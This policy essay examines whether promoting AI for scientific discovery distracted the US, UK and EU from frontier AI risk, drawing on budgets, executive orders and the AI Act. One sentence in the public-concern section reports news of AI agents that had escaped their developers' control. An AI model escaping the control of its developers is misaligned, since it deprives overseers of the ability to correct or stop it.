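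The AI for Science Strategy followed a month later and promised a framework for "AI scientists" that would add guidance. Ministers had put off the frontier bill long before then, so the strategy cannot have been their original justification for the delay. Developers' cooperation with AISI is still voluntary.

### Europe as the test case

Since 2025, EU officials have tried to promote science while rejecting light regulation of AI developers. The legal details that make this possible are in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Officials could not consistently do both if science really required light regulation.

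European legislators did use science as a reason for fewer rules, but only for science itself. They wrote in the act's preamble that it "should respect freedom of science", and they exempted AI systems and models built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A second exemption covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. This is the modest version of the fourth link that Google praised in its 2025 blueprint.

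Suppose a university team trains a model to find signs of cancer in tissue samples for a study of how tumours grow. The AI Act exempts this model. If a company then sells the same model to hospitals for diagnosing patients, the company must meet the rules for high-risk products. The requirements therefore begin when a mistake could harm a patient. The exemption does not remove every burden, because a university that hopes to commercialise its work still has a reason to keep good records from the beginning.

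General-purpose models do not qualify, because nobody builds them solely for research. Since August 2025 their developers have had to document how they made a model, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a policy on copyright. The EU presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must then test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines.

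A chemist who uses Claude in her research has none of those duties, because they fall on Anthropic. If her laboratory retrains an open model on chemical data, the laboratory counts as the developer of a new general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few university groups could afford that much computing for a frontier model.

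EU officials have since relaxed other parts of the law. In November 2025, the month it launched the RAISE pilot, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The delay was part of a "digital omnibus" of amendments to several digital laws. The rules had been due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

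The Commission's main reasons for lightening Europe's rules were that the technical standards were not ready and that companies faced too much paperwork. The changes largely benefited companies that sell or use AI for purposes such as recruitment. They left in place the core duties for general-purpose models, including the obligations on frontier developers that matter most for severe risks.

The European case shows that a government can legally and politically combine the two policies. It is much weaker evidence that the rules do not harm science, because the duties on frontier developers are recent and RAISE has barely begun to fund research. RAISE's slow start has more to do with Horizon Europe's procedures and budget than with the AI Act. The act also cannot have caused Europe to lose its lead in scientific papers that use AI, since China and the United States overtook it years before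 the act existed.

| Document | Reason given for the approach to rules | Result of the test | Short quotation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on "barriers", January 2025 | Global dominance | Rests on something else | "barriers to American AI innovation" | Federal Register |
| Vance's Paris speech, February 2025 | A new industrial revolution | Rests on something else; health care is in a list of benefits | "kill a transformative industry" | CIO Dive |
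| US Action Plan, introduction, July 2025 | Winning a race that will bring discoveries, among other benefits | Side by side, with an indirect link | "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" | The White House |
| US Action Plan, biosecurity chapter | Misuse of advances in biology | Argues from science to a new rule | "rather than relying on voluntary attestation" | AGORA |
| US order on state laws, December 2025 | The race, and the cost of fifty sets of rules | Rests on something else | "minimally burdensome national standard" | The White House |
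| US industry accord, September 2026 | Company responsibility and public trust | Rests on something else | "every company is responsible" | Free Press Journal |
| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | Investment and adoption | Rests on something else | "source of strength" | UK government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Freedom of science | Argues from science to fewer rules, for research only | "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" | AI Act |
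| EU strategy for AI in science, October 2025 | Trust as a European advantage | Side by side, with binding rules | "strategic opportunity" | European Commission |

The AI Act is the strictest government text in the table and the only one that gives science as a direct reason for fewer rules. Kratsios's July 2026 call for lighter rules concerned drugs, drones and nuclear power, and Google's 2025 request was for a research exemption. None of these documents contains the stronger claim that frontier developers should be exempt from binding duties because science would otherwise suffer.

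A critic could reasonably object that readers may come away from the Action Plan's introduction believing that cures depend on deregulation, even if nobody says so, because Trump's advisers put the two on the same page. The objection is less convincing for the orders of January and December 2025, which changed policy without mentioning cures.

### How rules can slow research

Rules on AI could harm science even if politicians seldom say so. The best evidence comes from data protection. American researchers led by Francis Collins, then head of the National Institutes of Health, had worked with Finnish colleagues on the genetics of type 2 diabetes for more than two decades. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, Finland's national health institute stopped sharing data with them, as the magazine *Science* reported in 2019. The institute did not believe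 that an American government agency could give the legal guarantees the law required.

EU legislators did not intend the GDPR to obstruct diabetes research, and they included special provisions for science. But an official who shares data unlawfully can expect trouble, while one who refuses faces little risk, and patients who might have benefited from the study will never know. An exemption helps only if the people who need it are confident that it covers them. The Commission has implicitly accepted part of this criticism by proposing, in its digital omnibus package, to define scientific research in the GDPR and make it easier for researchers to reuse personal data.

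The same could happen with frontier models, particularly now that scientists use them as everyday tools. A Genesis team with a nine-month grant might plan to use a new model to design its experiments. If a regulator delayed the model by three months, the team would lose a third of its time. The AI Act's research exemption would not help, because the developer built the model for general use.

A duty of care could affect scientists in a less visible way. A company that fears lawsuits may train its model to refuse any question that sounds dangerous, including many legitimate questions in virology and toxicology. Virologists would then have a worse tool than scientists who study crystals, even though no rule applied to the virologists themselves.

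The usual reply is that most proposed frontier rules leave scientific users out because they apply to the companies that develop the models, though few exempt scientists by name. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes a federal draft from June that focuses on frontier developers and does not directly cover most organisations that only use AI. The version of New York's frontier AI law that legislators passed in June 2025 excluded universities doing academic research. California's law of September 2025 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 calculations. In the same law, legislators began planning a public computing cluster for researchers.

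Scientists who train their own models are unlikely to reach such thresholds. The largest allocation on Britain's national AI service is 1.4 million GPU hours. If each GPU performed 400 trillion calculations a second, a team using the full allocation would perform about 2 × 10^24 calculations, a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a fiftieth of California's. A narrow scientific model usually needs far less computation.

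This addresses the complaint about direct burdens but not the one about delays and refusals, which reach scientists through the developer. Lawmakers could reduce delays and refusals by setting short deadlines for a regulator's decision and by letting developers give vetted laboratories access to models, or to answers, that they withhold from the public. But vetting also takes time, and it favours large institutions over small, little-known groups.

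Scientists outside AI companies already wait for frontier models, even when no regulator is involved. In October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to produce hundreds of mathematics manuscripts, so its own researchers had the model before mathematicians elsewhere could try it. A regulator with the power to block releases would slow outside scientists only to the extent that it made them wait longer than the developer would have anyway.

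## Did the framing draw attention away from frontier risk?

Governments paid less attention to frontier risk in 2025 than in 2023, but most of the decline came before the science programmes began. Some of the attention returned in 2026, while those programmes were growing. Nobody seems to have studied directly whether promises of discovery make officials or voters think less about the dangers of frontier models, so the evidence comes from timing, budgets and documents.

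Attention is hard to measure, but four parts of it can be checked: what officials talk about, how much money and how many staff they assign, what rules and tests developers face, and how worried the public is. These can move in different directions. For example, a minister may stop mentioning a danger while her department keeps testing for it.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

Britain hosted the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and called it the AI Safety Summit. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". South Korea followed in May 2024 with a meeting on safety, innovation and inclusion. France called its summit in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and a year later India held the AI Impact Summit in Delhi.

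The agenda changed along with the titles. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, and about sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that contained little about severe harm. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and the British government complained that the text did too little to address national security. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

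Science played only a small part in this shift. In Paris, most of the time once given to safety went to investment, jobs and wider access to the technology. In Delhi, science was one of seven official themes, but so was "safe and trusted AI".

Measuring from the 2023 Bletchley summit also exaggerates the decline, because frontier risk received an unusual amount of attention that year. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, recalls that the editors of *Nature* wanted less discussion of existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity) and more of harms that were already happening. Some of the work begun at Bletchley also continued. An expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published an international report on AI safety shortly before the Paris summit and another before the Delhi summit.

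### Two institutes change their names

Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Most of the work removed from its remit was therefore unrelated to frontier risk.

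The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, changed the US institute's name to CAISI and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to be the industry's main contact in government and to look at "demonstrable risks", including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" makes it harder to justify work on loss of control, which is more speculative than a cyberattack.

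Neither minister gave scientific discovery as the reason. Kyle acted nine months before the AI for Science Strategy, and Lutnick acted almost six months before Genesis, so neither programme could have caused the change.

CAISI changed its name again after Trump's "Super Intelligence" order, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

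### What FASST had and Genesis lacks

The best documentary evidence for a shift comes from the Department of Energy (DOE). FASST, short for Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, was the Biden administration's plan for a programme much like Genesis. One of its four parts was about making AI models safe, secure and trustworthy, and the subtitle of the roadmap announcement included the phrase "Safe, Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Systems" (DOE, 2024). The words "safe", "safety" and "trustworthy" do not appear in Trump's Genesis order.

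| Subject | FASST announcement, July 2024 | Genesis order, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Make data from DOE facilities "AI-ready" | Standardise datasets and record their origin |
| Computers | Build energy-efficient AI supercomputers | Connect DOE supercomputers and secure cloud services |
| Models | "Trustworthy" foundation models for science and energy | Foundation models for particular fields, and AI agents |
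| Uses | Batteries, power grids, fusion and national security | At least 20 challenges, in fields such as biotechnology, fusion and chips |
| Research on AI itself | Study the "properties of AI systems at scale" | Accelerate AI development, with nothing on studying how models behave |
| Protection | Promote "safety, security, trustworthiness, and privacy" | Protect data, computers and inventions, vet users, and follow privacy and export laws |

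FASST and Genesis are nearly the same in the first four rows. The last two rows show a difference that matters for frontier risk: FASST's scientists would have studied large models as possible sources of danger, while security under Genesis mostly means keeping unauthorised people away from the models and data.

This counts against the distraction theory even though it also appears to support it, because FASST had the AI-for-science framing too. Jennifer Granholm, Biden's energy secretary, said that AI could "help unleash breakthroughs in energy technologies", and her department still included safety in the plan. The same laboratories, making much the same promises of discovery, produced one plan with a safety component and, after a change of administration, one without.

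The comparison is limited because the department wrote its text to win support for a proposal, while Trump wrote his to give instructions. Officials often promise more when they are seeking support. Congress never funded FASST, so nobody knows how much money would have gone to safety.

DOE may also be doing some of this work outside Genesis. DOE's *What is Super Intelligence?*, a web page at FASST's old address, lists "adversarial testing", in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. The tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and cyberattacks on the power grid. But the page looks like older text in which someone replaced "AI" with "SI" and missed a few places. The page shows that the department is still willing to advertise safety testing, but not how much testing it does.

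### Money and staff

In October 2025, three weeks before the AI for Science Strategy appeared, the British science department published its research budgets up to 2030. It gave AISI £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, a cash cut of 9 per cent but enough "to maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). With inflation of 2 per cent a year, the final year's £60 million would be worth about £55 million in 2025–26 prices. UKRI's budget rises by 13 per cent in cash over the same period. HM Treasury has since promised AISI more money, so the cut may not last.

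In the United States, CAISI has always been small. Congress allowed its Biden-era predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. For 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for AI work at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, a newsletter on federal spending. CAISI's budget limit was the same before and after Genesis began, so the science programmes cannot have reduced it.

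| | Testing frontier models | AI for science | Science money per unit of testing money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, strategy only | AISI, £240 million over four years from 2026 | AI for Science Strategy, up to £137 million over the same years | 0.6 |
| UK, all UKRI spending on AI | AISI, £240 million | £1.6 billion over four years | 6.7 |
| US, early Genesis funding | CAISI, up to $10 million in 2026 | $613 million in awards and calls, some of it spread over three years | 61 |
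| US, requests for 2027 | CAISI, $28 million | DOE's AI and quantum office, $1.2 billion | 43 |

British ministers plan to spend more on AISI than on the science strategy, which counts against the view that the strategy took money from safety. The American ratios of science spending to model-testing spending would be high even if the true figures were half as large. But testing a model costs far less than building laboratories and supercomputers, so a high ratio does not prove neglect. The American comparison also leaves out testing by the National Security Agency (NSA), whose budget is secret.

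The EU has no comparable ratio. The Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, but it also promotes innovation and robotics, and only one of its original five units was for AI safety. Dividing RAISE's €107 million by the cost of the whole office would therefore not show how RAISE's funding compares with spending on safety.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, sets out the Trump administration's request to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027 while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by about 14 per cent. The money would pay for tests of commercial AI for cyber, chemical and biological threats and for studies of advanced Chinese models. The officials justified the increase by "technological and marketplace dominance", so in this case the language of dominance was used to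 support funding for safety testing.

Other cuts suggest the opposite. The same budget would take $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian computer networks and already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) reports that research on AI and quantum technology gained in the same proposal. The White House justified the cut by accusing CISA of having concentrated on censorship, so what looks like a direct trade between science and security may not be one.

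Staffing shows the widest gap between the two countries. AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models and employs over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. CAISI's director lasted only a few days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been filling in.

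Two weeks after Fall left, NIST (2026) announced that it was joining Genesis with two projects, run by its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure. The person responsible for CAISI therefore also oversees an agency with new scientific work. This is one of the few places where the same manager has to divide time between the two policies, though nobody has shown that this harmed CAISI's work.

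### Thirty days, if the company agrees

Trump revoked Biden's rule on sharing safety test results ten months before he launched Genesis, and oversight of frontier models has since become somewhat stricter.

The main step was Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, officials design secret tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of power grids or hospitals, who can use it to find weaknesses in their own systems.

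Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, traces an earlier draft partly to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous to release to the public. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. BGR calls the final order a scaled-back version, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two texts nearly identical. If Lennett is right, Sacks changed little beyond delaying the order by less than two weeks.

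The limits are severe. Developers can refuse to take part, and Trump expressly ruled out any compulsory licence or approval. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company could offer only two. The secret tests cover only cyberattacks, not biological weapons or loss of control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, without outside experts to catch mistakes. It proposes that independent, federally funded research centres check the assessments. Officials finished the detailed framework in early August but would not tell CBS News what was in it (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026).

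Still, six months into Genesis, the administration was asking for early access to frontier models, and it had asked for nothing like that before. The order gives no role to DOE, which runs Genesis. That may explain why the two policies could develop at the same time, since most officials working on one had no part in the other. Kratsios is an exception because he leads Genesis and the order requires the other agencies to consult him.

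Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in early October, after meeting company leaders, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He has also asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks. Meanwhile, CAISI, which tests AI systems for the government, has stopped publishing its reports on how safely they perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften the findings to suit the industry, while others think a centre closer to the president might get more money.

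Britain has kept testing models and publishing the results. In July 2026 AISI warned that low-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, because a model that fails at a cyberattack may succeed when given more computing power. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A flat budget is therefore a bigger problem than it would be if testing costs were steady.

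Gil also called for a "much more proactive" government approach to AI in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*. He wants officials to help shape new technologies before a crisis or before China gets ahead, instead of scrambling whenever a company produces an alarming model. His two requests to Congress were for more research money and a law to make Genesis permanent, not for safety testing. Still, his position suggests that someone can be enthusiastic about science without believing that government should stand aside.

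### What the public worried about

Two weeks before Trump launched Genesis, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that warnings about extinction had "not produced sustained mobilization". In their tests of campaign messages, people responded more to nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Frontier risk had therefore not become a popular cause before any of the three science programmes could have distracted people from it.

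Concern about frontier risk rose sharply in September 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, reported a surge of attention in *AISN #81* after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. In November, ABC News described "public anxiety growing" over AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. These accounts come from campaigners and journalists, not polls, so they cannot show how many people changed their minds.

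In the same months, the White House promoted science as hard as ever, announcing its $5 billion for Genesis in July and the companies' $2.4 billion in October. If the publicity was meant to calm people, it failed, though people might have worried even more without it. The October science summit came nine days after the safety accord, and a suspicious reader could see it as an attempt to change the subject. Counting news stories on both topics before and after each event would be a simple way to check, but there seems to be no published count.

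The closest experimental evidence is about distraction from present harms rather than from frontier risk. Critics of the Bletchley agenda said that talk of extinction made people forget present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

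The catastrophic headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than a catastrophe throughout. In the second study, readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which hinted at distraction but fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The effect did not appear in the larger third study.

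Gilardi concluded that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. The experiments give good reason to doubt that worrying more about one kind of risk means worrying less about another. They are only indirect evidence about the science framing, because Hoes and Gilardi tested whether one fear displaces another, not whether hope displaces fear. A cheerful headline might reassure people in a way that a frightening one does not. The experiments also measured opinions minutes after people had read a few headlines. A finance ministry works differently, since money it spends on one purpose is unavailable for another.

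The group that read about AI's benefits provides a closer test of whether the framing draws attention away from frontier risk. Hoes and Gilardi do not report whether those headlines lowered concern about catastrophe, but their data are public, so another researcher could check quickly. A new experiment could replace the general benefits with promises of medicines and clean energy, and ask participants about cyberattacks and biological weapons as well as extinction.

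### Other explanations

The 2024 American election explains more of the timing than anything else. Trump dropped Biden's testing requirement on his first day, and his officials renamed the safety institute within five months. The election also explains why safety disappeared between FASST and Genesis. Britain had no change of government in 2025, but its ministers reportedly delayed their AI bill partly to stay in line with Trump, so the American election may have influenced policy there too.

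Competition with China would lead officials to keep the safety work that helps them compete and neglect the rest, which fits the American evidence well. CAISI's budget request includes the study of Chinese models, and the June order is about defending networks and stopping rivals from stealing technology. Neither document gives much attention to loss of control, where prevention gives neither country an advantage over the other. Trump responded to that risk in September, but only after a series of incidents had made it hard to ignore.

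The desire for economic growth is more important in Britain and France. It was behind much of the Paris agenda, and ministers cited investment as a reason for postponing the British bill. The desire for growth can also be a reason to support testing, because customers may buy more AI if they trust it.

Lobbying is harder to trace. Sacks's reported intervention in May is the clearest case, and publishing the rejected draft would show what the intervention achieved. Not all companies lobby against oversight. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press.

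The science framing could have added to any of these. If it had its own effect, attention to frontier risk should have fallen further after November 2025. That mostly didn't happen, since oversight increased in 2026, although CAISI's silence fits the prediction. Attention should also have fallen most in offices that handle both science and frontier risk. There is some support for this in Britain, where ministers left AISI out of a science strategy written in AISI's own department. Finally, officials should sometimes have mentioned discoveries when they turned down safety work. No public example of this has come to light, but officials would be more likely to say it in a meeting than to write it in a strategy.

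Europe is a useful comparison because it used the science framing without Trump or a general retreat from frontier rules. If the framing reliably weakened attention to frontier risk, the AI Act's duties on frontier developers should have been among the first rules the EU dropped.

Internal records could reveal more than public documents about whether the framing drew attention away from frontier risk. Ministers' diaries, for example, could show whether meetings on Genesis or the British strategy replaced meetings on frontier risk. Researchers could also run an experiment in which they give officials the same imaginary budget, but describe AI to half of them as a source of cures and to the other half as a general technology. They could then compare how much each group spends on testing.

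### Distraction, compatible policies or little effect

Critics can build their best case for distraction on an argument from Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He says that people can get cures and other benefits from "tool AI", systems built for a purpose and kept under control, without a race to build superintelligence. If he is right, a politician who uses AlphaFold to celebrate AI in general draws attention to the safe part of the technology while companies build the dangerous part. Critics can add that Genesis dropped FASST's safety component, that American science funding is dozens of times larger than CAISI's budget, and that the British strategy contains one sentence on misuse.

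Tegmark's argument is about the kind of AI that companies should build, so applying it to these programmes requires an extra inference. It is a good description of what the science documents leave out but a weaker explanation of why, because each omission could plausibly have another cause.

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the June draft on state AI laws, treats the two policies as compatible. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for his bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). At the same meeting it voted 29–0 for his bill to make permanent a shared service that gives researchers computing power and data. He proposed the second bill partly for safety reasons, because he wants researchers outside the large companies to be able to develop trustworthy AI.

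The bill would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Even his larger sum would be less than a tenth of what the White House requested for DOE's AI and quantum office. Members of Congress can easily vote for both policies, so the real test of whether the policies are compatible will be how much Congress decides to spend on each.

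The framing may have drawn little attention away from frontier risk. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, advises readers to assume that claims of distraction are false, while admitting that some critics do use one worry to dismiss another. The history of the programmes also suggests that the framing had little effect. IFP found that Genesis drew largely on projects already under way, and the R Street Institute, which supports Trump's approach, described victory over China as his administration's top priority. Neither was writing about frontier risk, but if the laboratories were already doing much of the science and competition with China was driving the policy, there was little for the new framing to change.

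This view fits the timing best but is the hardest to prove. The science language could have slightly influenced many decisions, such as which briefing a minister read first, without visibly affecting any budget or law.
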